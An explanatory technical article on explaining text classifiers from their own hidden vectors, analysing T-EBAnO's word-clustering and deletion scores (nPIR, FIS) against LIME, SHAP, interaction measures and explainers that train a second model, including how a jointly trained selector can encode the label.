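# Explaining text classifiers from their own internal representations, without training a second model

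## Hidden vectors, word deletion and the parts an explanation method may train

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as toxic or clean, positive or negative. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which return a probability for each class without explaining how they reached it. Explanation methods try to supply the explanation afterwards, usually by marking the words that changed the probability. Some train a second model to choose those words. Others use the numbers the classifier has already computed for each word to group the words it treats alike, then test how the output changes when a group is removed. T-EBAnO, a system from the Politecnico di Torino, works this way. In *Trusting deep learning natural-language models via local and global explanations*, Ventura, Greco and colleagues (2022) argue that it explains better because it has no second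 model to train.

Their opening example comes from a network that flags toxic comments. It gave "Politician-1 is an awesome man" a 0.17 probability of being toxic and "Politician-1 is an intellectual" 0.89 (the placeholder hides a real surname). Neither sentence is toxic, although the network classifies about 90% of its test comments correctly. Several explanations are possible. For example, "intellectual" may have appeared mostly in sneering comments during training, or the surname alone may raise the score and "awesome" lower it. To choose between them, one has to inspect or interfere with the network whose output needs explaining (call it the predictor).

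### From tokens to hidden vectors

The predictor first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The toxicity predictor uses 300 numbers per word, and its lookup table started from GloVe, a public set of word vectors. At this stage, "intellectual" has the same 300 numbers in every sentence. Each later layer computes a new list for each token, called a hidden vector, from the previous layer's lists for that token and others. After a few layers, the hidden vector for "intellectual" depends on the rest of the sentence. A final layer converts hidden vectors into class probabilities.

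The toxicity predictor is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which does its mixing one token at a time. At token $t$ it has the hidden vector $h_{t-1}$ from the previous token, a memory vector $c_{t-1}$ called the cell state, and the current token's input vector $x_t$. From these it computes three gates, which *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) writes as

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + V_i x_t), \quad f_t = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + V_f x_t), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + V_o x_t)$$

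where the $W$ and $V$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ squeezes every entry to between 0 and 1. The memory then becomes $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\tilde{c}_t$ is a candidate update computed from the same two inputs. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes into $h_t$. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the case of a text whose first token matters most: training can produce gates that leave the hidden vector alone after that token. The toxicity predictor stacks two LSTM layers, each with one pass from left to right and one from right to left.

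*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a network with no running memory. Its tokens come from a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces, so a rare word may become several tokens. The base version has 12 layers, each of which computes 768 numbers per token. In every layer, a step called self-attention recomputes each token's vector as a weighted mixture of contributions from all the tokens on both sides, so the vector for "bad" can draw on "not" in a single step, however many words lie between them. BERT first learns to fill in hidden words in a large corpus, and then a second round of training on labelled examples turns it into a classifier. To classify a text, it puts an extra marker in front and passes only the marker's final vector $C$ to the output layer, which computes $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^{T})$ with one row of $W$ per class.

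In the set-up of Devlin and colleagues, the vectors that BERT's top layer computes for ordinary words have no further path to the class probabilities, which makes it awkward to explain BERT from its word vectors. These top-layer vectors may well resemble the ones in lower layers, which do have such a path, but they can help explain the output only through that resemblance. MLWE (multi-layer word embedding), T-EBAnO's step for grouping words by their hidden vectors, adds up the vectors from BERT's last four layers. For the toxicity LSTM, it uses only the lookup table, whose vectors don't yet reflect context. These choices don't make the groups wrong, but other evidence has to show that a group matters to the output.

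### Local explanations and the deletion test

A local explanation accounts for one prediction on one text, while a global explanation accounts for the predictor's general behaviour. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on local methods because global understanding often requires a special kind of model or major changes to an existing one. Even a few local explanations can reveal a serious flaw in a classifier. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explained predictions from a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

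The simplest way to interfere with a predictor is a deletion test, which means deleting some words, running the predictor again and comparing the probabilities. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) proposed this as a general method for single words, phrases, individual entries of a word vector and hidden units. The paper also used deletions that improve the predictor's decision to find where it was giving weight to the wrong thing.

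Ventura and colleagues illustrate the test with a review that BERT labelled negative with probability 0.99: "This film was very awful. I have never seen such a bad movie." Deleting "awful" and "bad" together flips the label to positive. The pair scores 0.998 on nPIR (normalized Perturbation Influence Relation), their measure, from −1 to 1, of a word group's influence on a class. Deleting the whole first sentence changes nothing, and that sentence scores 0.000. This result doesn't justify their conclusion that the sentence is not relevant to the predictor at all, because "bad" remains in the second sentence and may be enough for a negative label without "awful". A deletion test on one group measures how the output changes when only that group is removed, so two redundant pieces of evidence can each score zero.

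Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, trace this weakness to the assumption behind such tests that different parts of a text contribute independently of each other. They record the assumption without endorsing it. Their paper is better known for distinguishing faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the predictor did, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. A reader who dislikes Politician-1 may find it plausible that the surname triggered the 0.89, whether or not it did.

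Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew how the predictor worked would not need the explanation. They also reject checking whether users make better decisions with the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the predictor is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve even though every highlight was false. The argument seems sound, because the users' decisions would improve regardless of what the highlights claim about the predictor.

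Most evidence on faithfulness comes from deletion tests because they require no human judgement, but they are only a proxy for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions, so their results can change with the task and the model, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

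### LIME and SHAP

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the predictor's behaviour around one text. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing and runs the predictor on each. It then fits a linear model, the surrogate, that estimates the predictor's output from which words are present. A copy at distance $D$ from the original gets weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, so closer copies count more. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation, and a cap on the number of words keeps it readable. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear surrogate when the predictor is highly non-linear even close to the text. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting itself introduces sources of uncertainty.

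SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides credit for the output among the words by a rule from game theory. A word's credit is the change in the output when that word is added to the text, averaged over every possible order of adding the words. In an example with invented numbers, the predictor gives "The film was not bad at all" a positive probability of 0.8, compared with 0.1 without "not", 0.4 without "bad" and 0.5 without either. If only these two words are added or removed, "not" changes the output by −0.1 when added first and by +0.7 when added second, so its credit is 0.3. For "bad" the changes are −0.4 and +0.4, so its credit is 0. The credits add up to 0.3, the difference in output between the full sentence and the one without either word. With $M$ words the exact calculation needs $2^M$ combinations, over a million for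 a text of twenty words, so in practice Kernel SHAP estimates the credits from a sample by fitting a weighted linear model, much as LIME does. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, add that there is no clear right way to remove a word.

### What "inter-word relation" can mean

Ventura and colleagues object that methods like these treat each word separately and miss the relations between words that the network has learned. "Relations between words" can mean at least three different things, and the example "not bad at all" is enough to show the differences.

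The predictor may compute similar hidden vectors for two words, such as "at" and "all". T-EBAnO finds words with similar vectors using two standard statistical tools. Principal component analysis shortens the vectors by keeping only the directions along which they vary most. K-means clustering then splits them into $K$ groups by assigning each vector to the nearest group average, recomputing the averages, and repeating until the groups stop changing.

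Two words may also have a joint effect on the output, beyond what each does alone. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, define it by comparing the output $p$ on four versions of the text, which differ only in whether the two words are present:

$$\text{joint effect} = p_{\text{both}} - p_{\text{first only}} - p_{\text{second only}} + p_{\text{neither}}$$

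With the invented numbers above, this comes to 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8, a large joint effect, even though SHAP gave one of the two words no credit. Deleting both words as a group would show a drop of only 0.3. A deletion test on a group therefore measures the group's total influence but gives little evidence of whether its words work together. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) give a real example in *Explaining Explanations*. On "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, predicted positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive joint effect. A simpler convolutional network predicted negative with 97.6% confidence, and its main joint effects were negative, between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad".

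Finally, one word may change another word's vector. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) measures this in BERT by masking "bad" and recording the vector at its position, then masking "not" as well and recording how far that vector moves. Repeating this for every pair of words gives a table of influences without using class probabilities.

These relations can occur independently. Two synonyms can have almost identical vectors and simply add to each other's effect, while "not" and "bad" have vectors that are far apart but together reverse the output. Evidence that a method finds one kind of relation is therefore not evidence that it finds another.

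### How much a method trains

Whether an explanation method works "without training a second model" is a matter of degree, because methods differ in what they fit and how much data they fit it to.

| What the method fits | Data it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The text itself | Deleting each word in turn; masking words in pairs |
| A clustering or a surrogate | One text, and in some cases altered copies of it | T-EBAnO's MLWE step; LIME; Kernel SHAP |
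| A clustering | Hidden vectors from a whole corpus | Groups of vectors that recur across many texts |
| A probe | Hidden vectors with labels | A small classifier that reads part of speech from a vector |
| A full second network | A training corpus | A selector that picks the words for an explanation |

Palikhe and colleagues describe a probe as a lightweight classifier that researchers train on a frozen model's vectors to find out which properties those vectors contain. The bottom row lists the learned explainers, such as the selector networks that Luo and colleagues survey, which pass only a few selected words to the predictor.

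T-EBAnO and LIME are in the same row because both fit something small afresh for each text and discard it afterwards. T-EBAnO clusters the predictor's hidden vectors, whereas LIME fits its surrogate to the predictor's outputs. Ventura and colleagues write that their method needs no "external resources", which distinguishes it from systems that train an autoencoder, a word selector or a reinforcement-learning agent beforehand, but not from LIME and SHAP. Their argument against those two is that they ignore what goes on inside the network.

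*Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features* (2021), a preprint, already takes word groups from the network's own vectors. By 2022 Ventura and colleagues make three claims for this approach. The first is that explanations built on the network's inner knowledge should be more precise, meaning more specific to what that network learned. They give no formula for precision where they make this claim, but the most natural reading is that the marked words should include those that moved the prediction and few others, which a deletion test can at least partly check. The second is that the search is smaller, because a handful of clusters leaves far fewer candidate groups to delete than the $2^M$ combinations of $M$ words. Counting runs of the predictor is enough to test this. The third is that explanations are more reliable without a separately trained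 explainer, which adds complexity and opacity of its own and so makes the explanation harder to trust. This claim is the hardest to test, because an explainer can be faithful or unfaithful whether or not it has trained parts.

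## How T-EBAnO groups words by the network's own vectors

All three claims depend on how T-EBAnO picks the groups of words it deletes. The method comes from image classification. In 2018, researchers at the Politecnico di Torino published the idea behind EBAnO (Explaining BlAck-box mOdels), which groups the pixels of a photograph and blurs one group at a time. T-EBAnO does the same with words, but deletes each group instead of blurring it.

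### Grouping pixels

EBAnO explains convolutional networks, which process an image through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every cell of a grid laid over the image, and the grids get coarser towards the output. In *Explaining deep convolutional models by measuring the influence of interpretable features*, Ventura, Greco and colleagues (2023) take the last five layers, each with 512 numbers per cell. They enlarge the grids to the image's full 224 by 224 pixels by interpolating between neighbouring cells. Each pixel then has 5 × 512 = 2,560 numbers, called its hypercolumn.

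K-means groups pixels with similar hypercolumns. It doesn't directly use colour or position, so objects in different corners of a photograph can end up in the same group. Ventura and Cerquitelli (2019), in *What's in the box?*, show a photograph in which this happened to four separate pizzas. Their version of EBAnO always made ten groups. The 2023 version tries every number from 2 to 10 and keeps the partition with the widest gap between its most and least influential groups.

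In the 2023 paper, Ventura and colleagues group hypercolumns instead of using an existing segmentation model, because such a model would outline a whole dog even if the classifier relied only on the dog's eyes. A segmentation model also has a fixed list of object types, so one built for road scenes would be useless for medical images. Hypercolumns come from the predictor, so groups of them can at least reflect the distinctions that the predictor has learned. The same reasoning led to MLWE. It is a good reason to try the predictor's own vectors, though it doesn't guarantee that K-means will find the dog's eyes.

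The main example is a photograph of a pizza that VGG16, a widely used image network, labelled "bottle cap" with probability 0.42 and "pizza" with 0.28. To explain the "pizza" score, EBAnO chose a partition into three groups. The topping strongly supported the class, the crust supported it less, and the table counted against it. To explain "bottle cap", it chose a partition into five groups, and the rim of the pizza had the most influence. Both explanations used the same hypercolumns, and only the choice among the partitions depended on the class.

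### From BERT's layers to groups of words

Every token already has its own vector in every layer, so a text needs no enlarging. For BERT, the whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Run BERT on the text and keep the output of layers 9 to 12, which is four vectors of 768 numbers for each word piece.
2. Add the four vectors together, entry by entry.
3. Where BERT has cut a word into pieces, average the vectors of the pieces, so that each word has one vector.
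4. Shorten the vectors by principal component analysis.
5. Run K-means on the shortened vectors with $K = 2$, then $K = 3$, and so on up to $K_{\max}$.
6. For every group in every partition, delete the group's words from the original text, run BERT again and record the new class probability.
7. Score each group and keep the best one.

Ventura and colleagues use four layers as a compromise because they expect vectors from the last layer alone to be too specific and vectors from the first layers to be too general. They rely on earlier research for the view that late layers hold most of the information about context. MLWE uses only the words that the predictor's tokenizer keeps, so if the tokenizer discards punctuation and very common words, MLWE leaves them out as well.

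The largest number of groups depends on the number of tokens $n$:

$$K_{\max} = \sqrt{n + 1}$$

Ventura and colleagues chose $\sqrt{n}$ as the maximum $K$ by experiment, as a compromise. A small, fixed $K$ would divide a long text into a few huge groups, each mixing influential words with words that have little influence. Letting $K$ rise to $n$ would mean testing nearly every word separately many times. The square root keeps the number of deletions, before any groups are merged, roughly proportional to the length of the text. It also limits how fine an explanation can be, since a 200-word review gets at most 14 groups, and even the finest partition averages about 14 words per group. K-means groups vary in size, so two or three decisive words may still form their own group, but only if their vectors are far enough from the rest.

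Steps 1 to 5 don't use the class probabilities, so MLWE would produce the same groups whether the user wanted an explanation of "positive" or of "negative". Ventura and colleagues write that groups of words with similar vectors are key concepts that "most probably" influence the prediction, but their own worked example gives this little support, since three of the five groups that K-means finds in it have no measurable influence. It is safer to treat the groups as candidates until the deletions in step 6 show which ones matter.

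K-means also normally starts from randomly chosen averages, and a different start can lead to different groups. The effect may be slight with a short text and a small $K$. In a long review, a borderline word could move into or out of the winning group between runs unless the user fixes the starting point.

### Scoring a deletion

Ventura and Cerquitelli measured influence as the class probability before blurring divided by the probability after it. In one example, VGG16 gave a photograph of a mouse on a tiled surface only a 5.1% probability of being a mouse. Blurring the mouse's outline cut this to 0.99%, a ratio of about 5. Blurring the lines between the tiles raised it to 7.49%, a ratio of 0.68. One problem with this ratio is that supporting groups can score anything from 1 to infinity, while opposing groups are limited to scores between 0 and 1. Another is that a fall from 5% to 1% gets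 the same score as a fall from 100% to 20%.

nPIR replaced the ratio. If $p_o$ is the probability of the class on the original text and $p_f$ its probability after the deletion, then

$$\text{nPIR} = \mathrm{softsign}\left[(p_o - p_f)\left(\frac{p_o}{p_f} + \frac{p_f}{p_o}\right)\right], \qquad \mathrm{softsign}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + |x|}$$

The difference $p_o - p_f$ sets the sign, which is positive when the deleted words supported the class. The sum of the two ratios is never less than 2, and it grows when one probability is many times the other. Exchanging $p_o$ and $p_f$ leaves the sum unchanged and reverses the sign of the difference, so a rise scores exactly the negative of the corresponding fall. The softsign function then squeezes the product into the range from −1 to 1. (The 2023 image paper prints softsign as $1/(1+|x|)$ in one equation, which would give a group with no influence the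 top score. The expanded formula that follows it there agrees with the version above.)

Suppose a deletion lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.50. The difference is 0.49, and the ratios add up to 1.98 + 0.505 = 2.485. Multiplying the difference by this sum gives 1.218, so the nPIR is 1.218 / 2.218, or about 0.55. The nPIR values for other drops from 0.99 are as follows.

| Probability after deletion | nPIR |
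|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 |

Ventura and colleagues count a group as highly influential when its nPIR is at least 0.5, and T-EBAnO automatically shows users only these groups. A group can meet this threshold if removing it lowers the predicted class's probability from 0.99 to about 0.56. In a task with two classes, the predictor still assigns the same label at 0.56, so removing a highly influential group may not change the prediction. The threshold is reasonable for finding words that matter, but the share of texts that pass it does not measure the share of predictions that T-EBAnO can overturn.

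Scores bunch together near the top of the scale. The two adjectives in the "very awful" film review scored 0.998, which means that removing them cut BERT's probability for "negative" to about 0.002. If it had fallen only to 0.01, the score would still have been 0.99. When the starting probability is low, the ratios can make a small change look important. A fall from 0.02 to 0.0002 scores 0.66, although the probability has moved by less than two percentage points. Ventura and colleagues intended this, because they wanted relative changes to count even when the probabilities are small. It rarely affects T-EBAnO in practice, since the class being explained is usually the predicted one, which seldom starts with a tiny probability.

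The image system has a second index, nPIRP, where the last P stands for precision. It compares a group's influence on the class in question with its positive influence on all the other classes, weighting each class by its original probability. When the 2023 paper returns to the image of the mouse on the tiles, VGG16 labels it "toilet seat". The lines between the tiles had the highest nPIR for that class but an nPIRP close to 0, because they supported several other classes about as much. This index is the closest the Turin researchers come to a formula for "precise", and it measures how specific a group is to one class, not whether an explanation has few unnecessary words. It would add little to a text task with two classes, because whatever lowers the probability of "negative" raises that of "positive", so no group can support both. T-EBAnO picks the winning group by its nPIR and size, without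 using nPIRP.

### Choosing the group to show

By nPIR alone, large groups would have an unfair advantage, because deleting most of a text is likely to remove whatever the prediction depended on. T-EBAnO therefore combines influence and size in a feature informative score ("feature" is its term for a group of words). If the group contains a share $s$ of the text's tokens,

$$\text{FIS} = \max\big(0.6 \times \text{nPIR} + 0.4 \times (1 - s),\ 0\big)$$

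The score weights influence more heavily than brevity, and Ventura and colleagues tested other weights in a separate experiment. T-EBAnO gives each partition the score of its best group, then uses the best group from the best partition as the explanation.

The paper's worked example is "Yesterday I saw a movie that positively surprised me", which a sentiment classifier labelled positive with a probability of about 0.99. The sentence has nine tokens, so $K_{\max} = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ and T-EBAnO tries dividing them into two groups and then three.

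| K | Tokens in the group | nPIR | FIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.990 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.001 | 0.134 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.999 | 0.911 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.000 | 0.267 |

At $K = 2$ the better group scores 0.6 × 0.990 + 0.4 × (1 − 3/9) = 0.594 + 0.267 = 0.861. At $K = 3$ the best group scores 0.6 × 0.999 + 0.4 × (1 − 2/9) = 0.599 + 0.311 = 0.911, so T-EBAnO returns this group of two tokens. Almost all of the improvement comes from the smaller size, since the influence was already close to its maximum with three tokens. (The paper prints 0.228 for the group of four, but the formula gives 0.223.)

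In the last two rows of the table, the group with an nPIR of exactly zero scores higher than the one with 0.001 because it is smaller. In a text of a hundred words, a single word with an nPIR of zero would score 0.396 for its size alone, more than the 0.38 of a group that covers half the text and has an nPIR of 0.3. This problem is limited, because a group with an nPIR of 0.5 or more can lose to a group with an nPIR of zero only if its share of the text is at least 75 percentage points larger. When no group reaches 0.5, however, the top group may rank first because it is small, so a user should check its nPIR before reading its words.

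T-EBAnO did not always choose in this way. The 2021 preprint, *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features*, divided each group's nPIR by its number of words and scored a partition by the difference between the highest and lowest results:

$$K_{\text{score}} = \max_{\kappa}\frac{\text{nPIR}_\kappa}{|\kappa|} - \min_{\kappa}\frac{\text{nPIR}_\kappa}{|\kappa|}$$

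where $|\kappa|$ is the number of words in group $\kappa$. On the nine-word example this would also pick $K = 3$, by about 0.50 to 0.33. But dividing by the number of words is a harsh penalty. A single word with an nPIR of 0.51 would beat a pair with 0.999, even though deleting the pair all but eliminates the class and deleting the single word leaves it with more than half its probability. In a nine-word text the newer score puts the pair well ahead, at 0.91 to 0.66.

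A drawback of the newer feature informative score is that it measures only support for the class. The preprint's rule gave its highest score to a partition with one word fully in favour of the class and another fully against it, much as the image version rewards contrast. The change hardly matters for a confident prediction, but in a close one, the words that lowered the probability may be half of the explanation. Users see them only if they open the remaining groups, which T-EBAnO keeps available.

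### Parts of speech, sentences and merged pairs

T-EBAnO also groups words in two ways that don't use hidden vectors. The first puts a text's adjectives, nouns, verbs, adverbs and remaining words into separate groups. The second treats each sentence as a group. T-EBAnO deletes these groups one at a time and scores them by nPIR, as it does with MLWE's groups. The part-of-speech groups help check whether the predictor relies on a sensible kind of word, since a good sentiment classifier ought to depend heavily on adjectives. The sentence groups help to show whether the predictor's answer came from one complete statement.

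Ventura's doctoral thesis, *Explaining black-box deep neural models' predictions, behaviors, and performances* (2021), is behind much of this work and explains why T-EBAnO has all three. People can easily understand adjectives and sentences, while MLWE's groups represent the network better but may be hard to interpret, because the network can relate words whose meanings are unrelated.

The simpler grouping does better on the "very awful" review. MLWE's best group is "was", "awful", "bad" and "movie", with an nPIR of 0.984. The adjective group, "awful" and "bad", scores 0.998. Applying the feature informative score to both, with the review counted as thirteen words, gives 0.94 for the adjectives and 0.87 for MLWE's group. These results give no evidence that "was" or "movie" contributed.

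One likely reason is that, by layers 9 to 12, BERT's self-attention has mixed contributions from the whole text into every word's vector. The vector for "movie" may resemble the one for "bad" partly because it has absorbed some of "bad". K-means compares these mixed vectors, but the deletion step removes words from the input, so deleting "movie" leaves "bad" in place to influence the remaining text. A word can therefore join an influential group because of what its neighbours added to its vector, and T-EBAnO has no later step that tests each word in the selected group separately and drops those with no effect.

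Two groups may matter together even when neither matters alone, like the redundant "awful" and "bad" in the earlier deletion test. T-EBAnO therefore also tests pairs of groups, such as adjectives with verbs, the first sentence with the third, or one MLWE cluster with another. It merges only groups from the same method, so it wouldn't combine the adjectives with an MLWE cluster. In the 2022 paper, merging is a regular step, but Ventura describes it as a fallback for texts where no single group stands out.

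Ventura and colleagues tested merging by explaining BERT's predictions on 400 film reviews with and without it. The share of reviews with at least one group at an nPIR of 0.5 or more rose from 33% to 70% for parts of speech, from 22% to 30% for sentences and from 75% to 86% for MLWE. Some of this gain must come from deleting more text, because the threshold ignores group size and adjectives and nouns together can make up much of a review. For images, Ventura found only a weak correlation, 0.17, between nPIR and the number of pixels in a group. This is somewhat reassuring, but blurring part of a photograph is different from removing words, so the result may not hold for merged word groups. The large rise for parts of speech would also make sense if sentiment often depends on phrases such as "bad film", whose two words belong to different groups until T-EBAnO merges them.

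The researchers also tried replacing words with their opposites instead of deleting them. In the same review, changing "awful" to "nice" and "bad" to "good" produced an nPIR of 0.999, while changing "was" to "differ" and "have" to "lack" produced nonsense and an nPIR of 0.000. All the main experiments use deletion because many words have no opposite, others have several, and opposites help little when the classes are news topics rather than positive and negative. In principle, though, replacement can keep the text grammatical. Deleting MLWE's group from the review leaves "This film very. I have never seen such a", and the broken sentences may cause part of the change in BERT's output.

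### What comes from outside the predictor

Ventura and colleagues claim to need no external resources. This is accurate for MLWE on BERT, because principal component analysis and K-means work only on data from the predictor. For the same reason, the class-wide scores, which combine the explanations of many texts, use only MLWE's groups.

The part-of-speech grouping needs a tagger, a program that labels "film" as a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. Taggers are usually trained on hand-labelled text. A user of T-EBAnO can take one off the shelf instead of training it, but it is still separate from the predictor, and its mistakes end up in the explanation. If it tags "awful" as an adverb, the deletion of all adjectives will miss the word, and adjectives will look less influential than they are. This is still a much smaller dependence than relying on a network trained to select the words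 of an explanation, because a tagger isn't trained on the classes and can't learn to favour words that merely look convincing. Replacing words with their opposites also needs an outside list of opposites. The claim of independence therefore fits MLWE and the sentence grouping better than T-EBAnO as a whole.

MLWE requires access to the predictor's internals. To adapt it to a new network, a programmer has to specify which layers to read, how to combine them and how to turn word pieces back into words. Ventura considers the need for access a mild condition, because the people who build or deploy a classifier generally have it. Someone who can only submit texts and read the resulting probabilities could use LIME or T-EBAnO's other two groupings, but not MLWE.

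The toxicity LSTM raises a more serious problem because MLWE reads only its lookup table, which Ventura describes as static and derived from GloVe. GloVe's vectors record how words occur together in large collections of general text. The method still needs no external resource, in the narrow sense that these vectors were not made to produce explanations and are already part of the predictor when T-EBAnO reads them. But they contain little of what this network learned about toxicity. If training left the table unchanged, a toxicity classifier and a film-review classifier built on the same table would give MLWE the same vectors for the same text, however differently they treated its words.

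Ventura and colleagues could have used the toxicity predictor's LSTM layers instead. Each layer has 256 units in each direction, so it computes 512 numbers per token that depend on the rest of the comment. For ULMFit, another LSTM-based classifier in the same experiments, they do take a vector of 400 numbers per token from the LSTM encoder. For ALBERT, a variant of BERT, they use the last four layers, as they do for BERT.

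T-EBAnO still runs each comment with words deleted through the full toxicity network, so an nPIR of 0.9 is as real a measurement there as it is for BERT. But the reason the words were grouped together is different. BERT's late layers computed similar vectors for them in that text, whereas the toxicity LSTM's words may be grouped only because they appear in similar contexts in general English. A public table of word vectors would have shown that similarity without access to the network.

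## Arguments for and against leaving out a second trained model

Doing without outside resources is an advantage only if those resources do some harm. Ventura and colleagues argue that they do, and criticize three earlier explainers that train a component of their own. But how much harm a trained component can do depends on its job, and these three have very different jobs. One rewrites sentences, one chooses which words a classifier may read, and one searches for words to delete.

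### Three explainers with a trained part

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, train a network to rewrite sentences. They want to explain models that turn one sequence into another, such as translators. Their rewriting network is a variational autoencoder, which has two halves. An encoder turns a sentence into an average and a spread for a list of numbers, and a decoder turns such a list back into a sentence. Drawing several lists near the average and decoding them gives variants of the original sentence with roughly the same meaning. The method runs the translator on every variant and then fits a small regression for each word $y_j$ of the original translation:

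$$P(y_j \in \tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}) = \sigma\big(\theta_j^{T}\phi_x(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a variant, $\tilde{y}$ is its translation, and $\phi_x(\tilde{x})$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which original words remain in the variant. A large weight in $\theta_j$ links an input word to $y_j$. A last step divides the words into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them.

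The autoencoder is useful because its variants are meant to be proper sentences, whereas deletion leaves fragments. Ventura and colleagues object that it needs training in advance, which adds "a further level of opacity and complexity", and that the method mainly serves translation and similar tasks. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves call such training "notoriously hard" for text. An autoencoder that is good at preserving meaning may also replace "awful" with "terrible". The output then stays the same even though "awful" is missing, so the word looks unimportant in the regression.

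Their best numerical test doesn't settle whether this happens. They treated a dictionary of about 130,000 pronunciations as the black box and tried to recover which letters produce which sounds. On 100 words they had aligned by hand, the error rate was only about ten points above that of an alignment system trained on the full dictionary. But the variants were real dictionary words within two edits of the original, so the test didn't use the autoencoder, which is the trained component. The result therefore supports only the regression and the grouping.

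Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, train two networks together. A generator reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of being kept. An encoder then predicts from the kept words alone. If $z_t$ is 1 for a kept word and 0 for a dropped one, and $y$ is the correct answer, training minimizes the average of

$$\text{cost} = \lVert \text{enc}(z, x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

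The first term penalizes wrong predictions, the next penalizes long selections, and the last penalizes scattered ones. In the experiment on beer reviews, $\lambda_2$ was twice $\lambda_1$. Selecting five consecutive words from the middle of a review therefore added a penalty of $5\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2 = 9\lambda_1$, while selecting five isolated words added $5\lambda_1 + 10\lambda_2 = 25\lambda_1$.

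The reviewers rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate separately, and 994 reviews came with labels showing which sentences were about which aspect. The generator was trained without these sentence labels. For appearance, it kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a network that chose words by its attention weights and 38.3% for a linear classifier.

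Ventura and colleagues object that this approach needs a separate model, which makes the explanation "equivocal for the end-user". A simpler limitation is that the system can't explain an existing classifier, because it builds its own predictor. A company that uses BERT to flag toxic comments would have to replace it with a new classifier that works from extracts, and the explanations would be about the new classifier.

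The deletion search in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* explains an existing predictor, which stays fixed. A small network, called a policy, decides for each word whether to remove it, and the predictor then classifies the remaining text. If removing $|D|$ words changes the label, the policy receives a reward of $1/|D|$, and otherwise it receives nothing. The reward for changing the label is therefore 0.5 with two deletions and 0.1 with ten. A further penalty discourages scattered deletions. The policy learns by trial and error, and another network estimates the reward in advance to make training steadier.

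The policy bases its decisions on the predictor's vector for each word, so it draws on the network's inner knowledge in much the same sense as T-EBAnO's MLWE step does. A method can therefore use that knowledge and still train a second model on it.

Ventura and colleagues say that an external model affects the reliability of the explanation. With a trained search, for example, a poor explanation can come from the predictor or from the search, and the explanation alone can't show which. The paper on this search compares policies for two predictors of hotel ratings. For a memory network, the policy needed few deletions and mostly removed phrases about the right aspect of the hotel. For an LSTM, it removed more words, some of them about other aspects. The paper concludes that the memory network is the better predictor. The memory network was more accurate, but the policy may also have learned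 less well from the LSTM's vectors.

### How a selector can leak the label

Training a selector and a predictor together, as Lei and colleagues do, adds complexity. More seriously, the selector processes the whole text, so it can infer the class and signal it to the predictor through the words it selects.

Suppose there are 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive, and every one contains the words "the" and "film". In 900 reviews, one word such as "superb" or "dreadful" is enough to identify the sentiment, and the other 100 need two, such as "not bad". Training adds a penalty of 0.01 for each kept word. If a selector keeps these informative words, the predictor gets every review right with an average penalty of 0.011. Another selector could infer the sentiment from the full review, then keep only "the" if the review is positive and only "film" if it is negative. Once the predictor learns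 this code, it also gets every review right, and the average penalty is only 0.010. Keeping "the" for positive reviews and nothing for negative ones reduces the penalty to 0.005. Training that minimizes prediction error plus this penalty therefore favours selections that explain nothing.

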